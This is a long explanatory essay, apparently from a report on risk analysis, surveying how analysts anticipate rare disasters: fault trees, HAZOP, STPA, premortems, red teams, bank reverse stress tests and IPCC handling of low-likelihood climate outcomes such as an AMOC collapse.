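The Commission's own evidence also supports the view that officials could imagine the attack but had other priorities. Al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before 9/11. A week before the attacks, Clarke was still asking the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, "Is al Qida a big deal?" He later testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among at least tens of thousands of warnings. Other failures had little to do with imagination. Two future hijackers flew to Los Angeles in January 2000, after the CIA had learned of their meeting in Malaysia, but nobody alerted the FBI or the immigration service.

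The 9/11 Commission found that analysts had applied their methods for preventing surprise attacks to al-Qaeda's efforts to get chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, even though an attack with such weapons, like the 9/11 attacks, would have been unprecedented. The judge Richard Posner therefore went too far when he argued, in a 2004 review of the Commission's report, that people find it almost impossible to act against something that has never happened before.

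The two explanations are hard to separate, because people set priorities partly by how large a disaster they can picture. Even Clarke, in his memo, asked Rice to imagine hundreds of dead Americans, not thousands. The FAA's analysts had thought of the right scenario but dismissed it because they assumed hijackers wanted to negotiate. A longer list of scenarios would not have helped them unless someone had also challenged that assumption.

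### What people miss when a list is incomplete

In *Fault Trees*, first published in 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012) tested whether people notice when a list of dangers is incomplete. They showed participants a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start, with six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants then imagined 100 cars that would not start and divided them among the branches.

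Laypeople who saw the full tree put about 8 of the 100 cars under "all other problems" and another 39 under the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. A second group saw the tree without those three branches, so it should have put about 47 cars under "all other problems", but it put only 14 there. Mechanics did better, but they raised the figure by only about half as much as they should have.

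Some people may have assigned the missing faults to the remaining branches, for instance by blaming the battery for a bad starter. The researchers did not compare the estimates with records of real breakdowns, so the experiment cannot show which tree led to more accurate estimates. But it suggests that experts reviewing a reactor's fault tree could easily overlook a missing branch.

### Guide words

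A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, makes engineers consider failures they might otherwise skip. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes it as structured team brainstorming that dates from the 1960s. The team divides a plant into small parts, states what each part should do, and applies a fixed set of guide words to each of those intended functions.

Suppose a pipe carries cooling water to a tank of reacting chemicals. For the guide word "no", the team asks what would happen if no water flowed, and for "less", it considers a partly blocked filter. For "reverse", the team might realise that chemicals could flow back into the cooling system when the pump stops. The team records the possible causes of each deviation, the consequences and the existing safeguards, then decides whether to change the design.

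The guide words make the search systematic, but the team still has to know enough to answer the questions. Because the team studies one part at a time, it can also miss accidents in which every part works as intended.

### Unsafe control actions

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is meant to find accidents of this kind. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) describe the steps. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and check four ways in which each control action could be unsafe. Then they write a rule to prevent each unsafe action. For a spacecraft firing its engines to land, the four checks might give:

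| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The engines never fire, and the craft crashes |
| Present when harmful | The engines fire after landing and tip the craft over |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The engines fire too late to slow the craft |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The engines cut out above the ground |

NASA probably lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 because the software shut off its engines about 40 metres above the ground. Investigators concluded that the jolt of the legs unfolding had most likely set off the touchdown sensors earlier in the descent, which could happen without any part breaking. An STPA rule could have required the software to ignore any touchdown signal from before the final moments of the descent.

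Much of the evidence for STPA comes from its developers and users. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) cites the developers' claim that it finds software problems that older methods tend to miss. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies the method to advanced AI systems, cites a pilot at Google. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and knowing about them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a large benefit for little effort, but Google made the judgement in hindsight.

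Tetteh and colleagues built a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA. For every control action, the tool creates a slot for each of the four checks, and the model must describe an unsafe action or explain why none applies. With models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The model cannot skip a check, but it also writes the list of controllers. If it leaves out a controller, the tool creates no slots for it, and a reader may not notice the gap, as with the missing branches of the fault tree.

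### Estimating how many hazards a search has missed

Nobody has a complete list of a real system's hazards, so comparing two methods can show what one found and the other missed, but not directly what both missed. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking and releasing some animals, then counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. The same reasoning gives an estimate of how many hazards both methods missed. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and another finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The first team found two thirds of the second team's hazards, so its 40 may be two thirds of a total of 60. Together the teams found 50, which would leave about ten that neither found.

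This estimate is probably too low, because a hazard that is hard for one team to imagine is usually hard for the other as well. The estimate also depends on recognising when two descriptions refer to the same hazard. If the analyst had matched only ten of the 20 shared hazards, the estimated total would have doubled to 120. Tetteh and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared lists from different models. Matching by shared words found 43 to 61 percentage points less agreement than matching by meaning.

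### Combining every possibility

Morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, generates scenarios by combination. Analysts choose the dimensions along which cases can differ, list a few values for each and consider every combination. For attacks using vehicles, the lists might be:

- **Vehicle:** truck, boat or aircraft
- **How the attackers get it:** buying, hiring or seizing it
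- **Source of the damage:** explosives, or impact and fuel
- **Target:** government building, office tower or ship at sea

These give 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 combinations. Ruling out trucks that attack ships at sea and boats that attack buildings leaves 36. One of them is a seized aircraft that hits an office tower and does its damage through impact and fuel. In the 1990s this combination would have looked no more important than the other 35. The lists are also easy to write now that everyone knows what happened.

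Six dimensions with five values each give 15,625 combinations, too many to discuss one by one. Analysts can instead check which pairs of values are compatible, which takes only 375 judgements, and let a computer remove every combination that contains an incompatible pair. But they still cannot find a scenario that depends on a dimension they left out.

*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a similar approach using language models. The models choose from fixed sets of values and write a story around them, drawing on the confidential reports that NASA collects from American aviation. The choice of model and the wording of the instructions affected how realistic the scenarios were. The paper recommends expert review and warns that the method does not predict how likely an event is.

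### Premortems

A project team can look for weaknesses in its own plan with a premortem, which the psychologist Klein (2007) describes in *Performing a Project Premortem*. The leader presents the plan and then announces that it has failed disastrously. Team members each write down reasons for the failure on their own, then take turns reading one out until they have shared them all. The leader uses the list to strengthen the plan. In a premortem for one military software project, a member who had previously kept quiet pointed out that the program would run too slowly on laptops in the field. The developers turned out to have a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention.

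According to *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, a 1989 study of this "prospective hindsight" by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave about 30 per cent more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they imagined that it might. Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess whether the reasons were any good, so their study does not support Klein's claim that it found a 30 per cent improvement in the "ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes".

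Later experiments provide better evidence on premortems. In a 2016 study by Gallop and Bischoff, 101 experienced managers and engineers worked in teams on a plan to fit a new fuse to a torpedo, some using a premortem and others ordinary brainstorming. Judges scored the ideas without knowing which method had produced them, and the premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. They also found more of the serious risks missed in the real project on which the exercise was based. In timed field exercises, Army cadets committed fewer fouls after a premortem than after the standard military procedure, and took no longer.

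Many other studies measure confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 students to assess a plan for a flu lockdown, and a premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. In *Premortem* (2020), Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott found a similar drop among students judging a cybersecurity plan, and no clear difference between working alone and in groups. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident.

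Premortems may also lead people to blame failure on things outside their control. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 people who were predicting sports results, setting health goals or solving anagrams. Those who imagined failure became less confident, but they also blamed more of the failure on outside factors such as luck or the weather. They did no more than the others to improve their results.

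Teams that find weaknesses in their own plans may not fix them. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams that listed an average of about 18 reasons each why their game might fail. Many of the reasons concerned overcomplicated designs, but few teams simplified theirs.

### Red teams and scenario planning

Members of a red team take on the enemy's aims, resources and limits, plan an attack, and try it against the defenders on paper or in an exercise. The defenders fix the weaknesses and the red team tries again. The Commission thought the CIA should have done this analysis. A red team could have challenged the FAA's assumption by asking what al-Qaeda would gain from a hijacking without negotiations.

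In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American war game, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy force. He used small boats and a sudden missile barrage to sink 16 American ships in the simulation. The organisers put the ships back and restricted what he could do, and he quit in protest. They had some reason to continue, since thousands of troops were waiting to practise other parts of the operation. The American side went on to win, but the most useful result of the game was the loss of those ships at the start.

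Scenario planning deals with conditions that no one controls. Suppose a health ministry is preparing for a pandemic. It picks two important unknowns, such as whether the virus spreads before people feel ill and how soon a vaccine arrives. Two values for each give four futures, and the ministry tests its plan against all of them. A plan that relies on isolating the sick, for example, will do badly in the futures where people spread the virus before they have symptoms.

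In the best-known success, planners at Royal Dutch Shell described a sharp rise in oil prices to managers before the 1973 oil crisis. This is weak evidence for the method, because a company that writes many scenarios will sometimes get one right, and the story became famous because this one came true. In a 2019 exercise called Crimson Contagion, American health officials rehearsed a flu pandemic that began in China. They found shortages of equipment and confusion about who was in charge, and both problems recurred with COVID-19 a few months later.

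### Ranking a long list

Critics object that a long list of scenarios is useless unless someone can rank them. Clarke's remark about the number of warnings supports this objection, and language models may make the problem worse. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,000 cases from the car industry in which the motor drives the car when it should not. The models almost always identified who was in danger, but scored only about 0.2 out of 1 on explaining how the fault would lead to an accident.

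The models also had to rate each case by how often the driving situation arises, how bad the injuries would be and how easily the driver could regain control. A standard table turns these three ratings into an overall safety level. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare levels the same weight as common ones. Human reviewers had agreed on about 90 per cent of their assessments.

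Asking the models to write out their reasoning made them wrongly dismiss 41 per cent of the cases that engineers had rated as needing special safety measures, up from 15 per cent. The newest OpenAI model in the test was GPT-5.5, so later models may do better.

An organisation can avoid part of the problem by ranking safeguards instead of scenarios. Six of the 54 combinations of vehicles and targets involve a seized aircraft, and a stronger cockpit door would help against all six. It would also have helped against the hostage-taking that the FAA considered more likely, so the agency could have justified the doors without expecting suicide hijackings. But safeguards can create new dangers. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

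### Vivid detail

Another objection is that a detailed story can make an event seem more likely than it is. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people rate a possible event as more probable after imagining or explaining it. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group to estimate the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another group estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood, and gave a higher figure. The earthquake flood cannot be more likely, because it would also count as a flood in North America.

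Each added detail can only lower a scenario's probability. If a scenario has five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole scenario has about a 33 per cent chance of happening. It may still sound convincing, because every step is likely.

Detail does not always have this effect. Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to their fault tree changed people's estimates only slightly, but that splitting one branch into two made it seem more important. Analysts can therefore influence an estimate by how they divide up the possibilities. As a precaution, they can estimate the chance of the broad category, such as any attack using an aircraft, before anyone describes a particular attack. Explaining how events might turn out differently can also reduce the bias, if people find the alternatives easy to imagine.

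## Reverse stress testing: working back from failure to its causes

Bank regulators ask banks for a more formal version of the premortem, called a reverse stress test. The bank assumes that it has failed or lost a large part of its capital, then works out what could have caused this. Regulators adopted the idea after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when the usual ways of measuring banks' risks had failed badly.

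### Value at risk and the 2007–2009 crisis

Before the crisis, large banks relied heavily on value at risk, the loss a bank should exceed only rarely, such as on one day in 100. If a bank's daily results follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of £10 million, its 99 per cent value at risk is 2.33 × £10 million, or about £23 million. This figure does not show how bad the hundredth day could be or what might cause it. Banks therefore also ran stress tests, in which they chose a scenario, such as a 30 per cent fall in share prices, and calculated what they would lose.

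In August 2007 the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs said the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Andrew Haldane (2009), then a Bank of England official, pointed out in his speech *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* that if daily losses followed a bell curve, even a 7.26-standard-deviation loss should happen only about once in 13.7 billion years, roughly the age of the universe. The simpler explanation for Goldman's figures was that the model used to calculate them was wrong.

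Many of the models used data from the decade before the crisis, which had been unusually calm. The standard deviation of British economic growth was 0.6 percentage points from 1998 to 2007, compared with 2.7 since 1857. British regulators required banks to simulate a 1-in-25-year recession. The largest fall in output in the 25 years before 2007 was 1.4 per cent, but the average fall in such a recession over the long record was 3.8 per cent.

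The calm was harder to spot in share prices, whose monthly standard deviation was 4.1 per cent both in that decade and over three centuries. But the long record contained far more extreme months. Haldane estimated that anyone who used the calm decade to price insurance against a 50 per cent fall in British shares would have charged about a tenth of what the long record implied.

Banks also expected gains in one market to offset losses in another. How well this works depends heavily on correlations. Traccucci, Dumontier and colleagues (2019), in *A Triptych Approach for Reverse Stress Testing of Complex Portfolios*, cite a calculation for a fund that spreads its risk equally over 30 investments. If its managers expect no correlation between the investments but the actual correlation between each pair is 0.3, the fund's volatility is more than three times what they expected.

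The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, describes in *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009) how separate markets began to fall together. Mortgage defaults left investors unsure what complicated mortgage securities were worth, so they stopped buying them. Banks were stuck with loans they had planned to sell and became reluctant to lend to one another. Investors who needed cash then sold whatever they could, which pushed down the prices of assets unrelated to mortgages. Correlations from calm years could not capture this chain of reactions.

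Better data alone would not have fixed banks' stress tests. Banks' "severe" scenarios typically produced losses no larger than three months' earnings, and directors often dismissed harsher ones as implausible. Haldane recalled a pre-crisis meeting where officials asked why the tests were so mild. One banker replied that nobody had a reason to run a severe test, because in a shock that bad they would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the government would have to rescue the bank anyway.

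### Starting from the failure

In an ordinary stress test, a bank can get a small loss by choosing a mild scenario. A reverse test prevents this by fixing the loss in advance. Britain's Financial Services Authority required banks and insurers to have a procedure for reverse tests from December 2010, and its *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011) explains what it expected.

A firm first decides what would count as failure. The PRA Rulebook, which contains British rules for banks, gives the example of the point at which most of a firm's trading partners refuse to deal with it. This may happen well before the firm runs out of money. The mortgage lender Northern Rock met its capital requirements in the summer of 2007 but needed emergency loans from the Bank of England that September because investors had stopped lending to it.

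The firm then lists a wide range of scenarios and picks out the most plausible ones that would destroy it even if it used its existing rescue plans. It can rank these by likelihood without giving probabilities. Finally, it looks for ways to survive them. Suppose a lender finds that it would fail if three large funds withdrew their money in the same week. It could borrow for longer periods, borrow from more sources or hold more cash. These steps would help regardless of why the funds withdrew.

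### The most plausible route to a given loss

Many combinations of events can produce the same loss. If a bank has a statistical model of its markets, it can calculate which combination is most likely.

Let x be a list of adverse movements, such as a rise in interest rates and a fall in house prices, and let w list how much the bank loses per unit of each. The total loss is wᵀx, which means multiplying each movement by its weight and adding up the results. The covariance matrix Σ is a table of how much each factor varies and how closely each pair moves together. If the movements follow a bell curve in several dimensions, centred on zero, a scenario becomes less likely as xᵀΣ⁻¹x increases. The square root of this quantity, the Mahalanobis distance, is the scenario's distance from normal conditions in standard deviations, allowing for correlations. The most plausible scenario with loss L is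 therefore the x that

minimises xᵀΣ⁻¹x subject to wᵀx = L

At the minimum, Σ⁻¹x is proportional to w. Otherwise, a little less of one movement and a little more of another would give the same loss in a likelier way. So x = kΣw for some number k, and putting this into wᵀx = L gives k = L/(wᵀΣw). The solution is

x = ΣwL/(wᵀΣw)

Glasserman, Kang and Kang (2013) derive the same result in *Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood*. They note that some researchers call such a scenario the "design point", by analogy with the structural engineering term for the most likely way a structure would fail.

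Suppose a bank loses €2 billion for each percentage point that interest rates rise and €1 billion for each per cent that house prices fall, so w = (2, 1). The two factors are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 4, so their standard deviations are 1 and 2. The bank wants to know what would cost it €8 billion. Σw = (1 × 2, 4 × 1) = (2, 4), and wᵀΣw = 2 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 8, so x = (2, 4) × 8/8 = (2, 4). Rates rise by two points and house prices fall by 4 per cent, a movement of two standard deviations in each.

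Either factor alone could cause the same loss, but it would have to move by four standard deviations. The joint scenario is about 55 times as likely as either single-factor scenario (the ratio of their probability densities is e⁴). A bank that stresses one factor at a time may therefore conclude that only an extremely rare event could cause a loss this large.

The loss has a standard deviation of €2.83 billion (√8), so the chance of losing at least €8 billion is about 1 in 430. The 99 per cent value at risk is €6.6 billion, but the bank could not tell from that figure alone that it should worry about rates and house prices moving together.

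*Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull, 2026) rates a scenario's plausibility by the chance of a joint movement, in any direction, at least as far from normal. For (2, 4) this chance is 1.8 per cent, much higher than 1 in 430, because it includes movements that would make the bank money. The result also depends on how many factors are in the model. Adding eight factors that have no effect on the bank would raise it to 63 per cent. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) proposes a measure that does not depend on the number of factors. It is designed for the opposite problem, in which the analyst fixes a range of plausible scenarios and searches for the worst loss within it.

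### Calm data and curved losses

The formula is only as good as Σ. In the example, the most plausible scenario happens to stay at (2, 4) under all the conditions below, but its likelihood changes enormously:

| Conditions | Standard deviations | Correlation | Chance of losing at least €8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm years | 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 in 430 |
| Correlation rises | 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 1 in 96 |
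| Correlation rises and volatility doubles | 2 and 4 | 0.5 | 1 in 8 |

A bank that estimated Σ from calm years could find the right scenario and still dismiss it as too unlikely to plan for. With different numbers, it would get the scenario wrong as well.

In *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (2026), Sparviero and Viola allow analysts to estimate Σ from periods of distress alone, but crises are short. Traccucci and colleagues show that Σ has no inverse when there are more factors than days of data, so a month of about 20 trading days is too short for a model with 30 factors unless the analyst adjusts the matrix. In *A factor-model approach for correlation scenarios and correlation stress-testing* (2018), Natalie Packham and Fabian Woebbeking instead search for the most damaging correlations within a plausible range, though someone still has to decide how wide that range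 should be.

The formula also assumes that doubling a movement doubles the loss. But a bank that has sold certain options may lose money whether a price rises or falls, and its losses grow faster than the price moves. If the loss is the square of the price movement, a rise of 4 and a fall of 4 both cause a loss of 16, and the two are equally plausible. Traccucci and colleagues found that with squared terms there may be one, two, or infinitely many most plausible scenarios. If a computer search finds a crash and stops there, the bank could remain exposed to a boom. Hurlin and colleagues therefore collect other scenarios that cause the loss and are nearly as likely as the most plausible one, even if they involve quite different events.

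The most likely scenario is also a mild one, since it causes just enough damage to reach the chosen loss. Glasserman and colleagues calculate that, for large losses and typical heavy-tailed market data, this scenario is about 80 to 86 per cent as severe as the average scenario that reaches or exceeds that loss. A bank that prepared only for this scenario would be underprepared for most of the others.

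### The European Central Bank's 2026 exercise

In 2026 the European Central Bank asked the 110 banks it supervises directly to imagine a geopolitical event that would cut their CET1 ratio by at least three percentage points. This ratio is a bank's best-quality capital, mostly shareholders' equity and retained profits, divided by its risk-weighted assets. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets would have to lose about €3 billion for its ratio to fall that far.

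This threshold is easy to get wrong. Hurlin and colleagues, who built their method around the exercise, define the target as a 3 per cent cut in the ratio itself, which is only 48 basis points for a bank with a ratio of 16 per cent.

The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) explains that the target came from past crises. Over the past 15 to 20 years, in years when a national banking sector in the EU lost capital, the median loss was about 225 to 250 basis points. The banks could imagine an unprecedented cause, but the size of the loss was familiar, and only about a fifth of them chose a larger one. A bank whose capital ratio fell from 16 to 13 per cent would be badly weakened but still well above the basic minimum of 4.5 per cent, though regulators add further buffers to that minimum. The FSA had set a harder test by asking firms to imagine their own collapse.

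The most common triggers were wars, broken supply chains, energy shortages, sanctions, political instability, cyberattacks and a loss of economic confidence. About a quarter of the banks mentioned a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Others chose an escalation of the war in Ukraine, a trade dispute between China and the United States, or tensions over Taiwan. Most of the damage came from borrowers failing to repay loans or from lower interest income.

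Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to reach the target. The ECB notes that such a bank may have a low-risk business, or a model that understates the effect of shocks. It also found clear mistakes in some models, such as loan losses that fell during the crisis. Some banks assumed they would keep expanding through a severe downturn.

Many banks also paid little attention to the risk of running short of cash, which had been central to the crisis of 2007–2009. Regulators require a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to cover the cash it would expect to pay out in a month of stress. The median bank started with 186 per cent of the required amount and still had 163 per cent after a year of the disaster it had chosen.

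The rescue plans could all fail for the same reason, a weakness that was visible only when the ECB compared them. To rebuild their capital, 59 per cent of the banks would cut or suspend dividends, 50 per cent would reduce or stop new business, and 40 per cent would sell loans or other assets. A single bank can usually find buyers, but if some 44 banks try to sell in the same crisis, prices will fall and some banks may find no buyer. If half the banks stopped new lending, they could also deepen the recession.

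### Whether banks choose convenient scenarios

A bank that has to imagine a large loss can still choose a convenient cause. Its managers may prefer a distant war, for which nobody would blame them, to a collapse in the property loans they have been making. The ECB encouraged banks to look abroad by asking only about geopolitical events. It found that some banks' scenarios had no clear connection to their most important and vulnerable loans. Banks avoiding awkward questions would produce such scenarios, but poor modelling could too.

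Neither the FSA nor the ECB used the size of the imagined loss to set capital requirements directly, so a bank had less reason to hide a weakness, but also less reason to do the exercise carefully. However, the ECB can count poor analysis against a bank in its regular review, which may raise the bank's requirements.

Haldane wanted the authorities to design the scenarios because he thought officials should be less likely to forget past disasters. But he admitted that the authorities' tests before the crisis had relied too heavily on the calm decade. If every bank faces the same scenario, regulators can compare the results, but they learn nothing about dangers they haven't thought of. The ECB uses both approaches, since its banks also take part in an EU-wide test with a common scenario every two years.

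Regulators report that reverse tests help them better understand how each bank could get into trouble. The FSA hoped to find threats common to many firms, such as the failure of a shared supplier, and the ECB valued the variety of scenarios its banks produced. But these regulators were assessing their own exercises, and they looked at the quality of the banks' analysis, not how the banks fared in a later crisis. The overlap between the rescue plans is stronger evidence that the exercise was useful, because no bank could have found it by studying only its own plan.

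## Low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes in climate assessment

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research for governments in large assessments every six or seven years. Many of its findings concern changes that scientists can already measure, such as rising temperatures and seas, while others concern changes without precedent in modern records, such as the collapse of a major system of ocean currents.

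### Confidence and likelihood

IPCC authors describe uncertainty on two separate scales. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and reflects how strong the evidence for a finding is and how far experts agree about it. Likelihood is a probability. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define the terms for likelihood:

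| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

If you toss a fair coin, heads is about as likely as not, and you can say so with very high confidence. If someone may have weighted the coin, you might still guess 50 per cent, but with low confidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" when they don't know. If the evidence is limited and experts disagree, authors should report that and use neither the likelihood scale nor the confidence scale.

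In 2021 the IPCC stated with medium confidence that the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) would not collapse abruptly before 2100. The AMOC is a system of currents that carries warm surface water north, where it cools, sinks and returns south at depth. A planner cannot tell from "medium confidence" whether the chance of a collapse is 1 per cent or 20 per cent. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both* cites criticism that the distinctions between the IPCC's scales are unclear and that authors have applied them inconsistently.

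### What a likely range leaves out

Climate sensitivity is how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The IPCC's *Framing, Context and Methods*, a chapter of its 2021 Sixth Assessment Report, gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. If the probability outside each range is split evenly between the two ends, sensitivity could have a 17 per cent chance of being above 4°C and a 5 per cent chance of being above 5°C.

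Suppose, with invented numbers, that climate change would cost 5 per cent of the world's income on average if the sensitivity were below 5°C, and 100 per cent if it were above. The upper tail would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening but would account for just over half of the expected loss. A government that planned only for the very likely range would ignore that part of the loss.

Groups of experts may also make their ranges too narrow. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that assessment authors tend to converge on a shared view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion, as experts also do in formal elicitation. They also encourage authors to describe the tails of a distribution, with numbers where possible.

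The Sixth Assessment went further by examining "low-likelihood, high-impact" outcomes separately, including very high climate sensitivity, rapid loss of ice sheets and the collapse of ocean currents.

### Low probability and unknown probability

The Sixth Assessment's glossary defined low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes as ones whose probability is "low or not well known". Stocker, Belcher and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from Climate Tipping Point Science* that combining these two cases caused confusion. Geologists can estimate roughly how often eruptions as large as Tambora's in 1815 occur, so they can call one unlikely in any given decade. Nobody has a comparable record of how the AMOC responds to rapid warming. Calling its collapse "low-likelihood" suggests that someone has assessed the probability and found it low.

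In November 2025, a week before the Seventh Assessment's authors held their first meeting, 73 scientists met in Paris to discuss the problem. They proposed the term "High Impact Potential (HIP) events" for events whose probability is not well known but whose effects would be severe on a large scale (IPCC, 2026). The term covers slow changes, such as thawing permafrost, as well as sudden ones.

The Seventh Assessment will include the IPCC's first chapter devoted to abrupt changes and tipping points (thresholds beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly). The chapter's title still contains "low-likelihood high-impact events". The IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026) state that the workshop's proposals are not official IPCC policy, so the authors may choose different terms.

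The British Met Office's *Glossary of terms, and guidance* (2026) recommends the alternative term "high-impact climate possibilities" and advises scientists to stop using "collapse" and "shutdown". Macneill, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *An Up-HILL Battle*, counted 79 uses of "collapse" in the Sixth Assessment's volume on physical science, which never defines the word. For the AMOC, "collapse" can mean a large weakening that might be reversible, the crossing of a tipping point, the decline that follows, or a complete stop.

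Removing "low likelihood" from the label prevents false reassurance, but it doesn't give planners a probability. The Met Office tells its staff to state the probability of a particular outcome when scientists have one, and to say so when they don't.

### Building a storyline

A planner can still test a flood defence or a power grid against an event of unknown probability. Climate scientists describe such events with storylines, physically consistent accounts of how an event could unfold, given without a probability. Arnell, Hawkins and colleagues, in *High-Impact Low-Likelihood Climate Scenarios for Risk Assessment in the UK*, published six long-term storylines for Britain in December 2025:

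| Storyline | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced global warming | Very high emissions, strong carbon-cycle feedbacks or high climate sensitivity | Global warming well above 4°C by 2100 |
| Rapid fall in aerosols | Less of the air pollution that cools the planet | Up to 0.75°C of extra warming in the UK, peaking in 2040 |
| Volcanic eruption | A tropical eruption the size of Tambora | Up to 2.5°C of cooling, which fades within five years |
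| Stronger Arctic warming | A weaker winter jet stream, further south | UK winters 1.5°C colder by 2100 than they would otherwise be |
| Ocean circulation change | Collapse of the AMOC, or only of the subpolar gyre, a rotating current south of Greenland | UK cooling of 5–6°C for the AMOC or up to 2.5°C for the gyre |
| Enhanced sea-level rise | Rapid loss of ice from Greenland and Antarctica | Sea level 2.0–2.2 metres higher around the UK by 2100 |

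The team began each storyline with a possible cause outside the usual range of projections and drew a diagram of how it would affect British weather. They then looked for evidence of how large the effect could be. The evidence for the AMOC came from "hosing" experiments, in which modellers add fresh water to a simulated North Atlantic until the circulation collapses. The difference between simulations with and without the collapse gives the change in temperature and rainfall. The team assumed the collapse would begin in 2030 and have its full effect by 2050.

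The results for most of the storylines are adjustments that planners can add to an ordinary climate projection. For example, if a projection shows summer rainfall in southern England falling by 23 per cent by 2050, the AMOC storyline adds a further 25 percentage points, for a total fall of 48 per cent. The cooling of 5 to 6°C is likewise relative to the temperature Britain would otherwise have had after some global warming.

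Kay (2026), in *Hydrological impacts from transient high-impact low-likelihood climate scenarios for Great Britain*, ran five of the scenarios through a model of British rivers. Some made the expected changes worse and others partly cancelled them. In northern Britain, the increase in high river flows was smaller with stronger Arctic warming and larger with a collapse of the subpolar gyre. Kay thought the AMOC collapse was possibly the most worrying, because extra snow would substantially change river flows in the north. Adding a safety margin to an ordinary projection would only have made the expected changes larger, so it would not have revealed these effects.

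A storyline without a probability cannot show whether a precaution is worth its cost. Planners can partly avoid this problem by making decisions in stages. The plan for protecting London from Thames flooding uses an extreme sea-level scenario in this way, so engineers can keep the option of building larger defences without paying for them now. This works best when the sea rises slowly enough for people to anticipate it.

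The British storylines also leave out effects that would reach Britain from abroad, such as failed harvests. Stocker and colleagues note that research on an AMOC collapse has focused on cooling around the North Atlantic. A collapse would also shift the tropical rain belt south, which could matter more to farmers in Africa and Asia than the cooling would to people in Britain.

### Looking for warning signs in the Atlantic

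People could prepare in stages for a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) if they had enough warning. The AMOC may have a tipping point because it helps to sustain itself. It carries salty water north, and the salt makes the water denser, which helps it sink and keeps the current going. Meltwater from Greenland dilutes the salt, so less water sinks, and the weakened current carries less salt north.

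Physicists often picture such a system as a ball in a valley. As the system approaches a tipping point, the valley gets shallower, and the ball takes longer to roll back after a push. This is called critical slowing down, and in principle it shows up in ordinary fluctuations long before the system tips. In a simple model, the circulation's departure from its average strength, x, changes from year to year as

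x(next year) = a × x(this year) + random noise

The number a is the autocorrelation, a measure of how closely each year resembles the last. It equals the fraction of a disturbance that remains after a year, so a is 0.5 if half remains. The variance of x, a measure of the size of its swings, is the variance of the noise divided by 1 − a². It is therefore about four times as large when a is 0.9 as when a is 0.5. At the tipping point, a reaches 1 and disturbances no longer fade.

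In 2021 the physicist Niklas Boers reported signs of slowing in records of Atlantic temperature and salinity. Two years later, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated when the AMOC would tip by extending the rising trends in variance and autocorrelation in sea-surface temperatures since 1870. Their estimate was around the middle of this century, with a 95 per cent interval of 2025 to 2095.

Scientists have measured the AMOC directly only since 2004, so the Ditlevsens had to assume that surface temperatures in one region reflect its strength. Sailors once measured seawater temperature in buckets and satellites now measure it from orbit, so a change in variance may come from the instruments. In 2024 Maya Ben-Yami, Boers and two colleagues repeated the calculation with different data sets and assumptions, and their estimated tipping dates ranged from 2050 to 8065.

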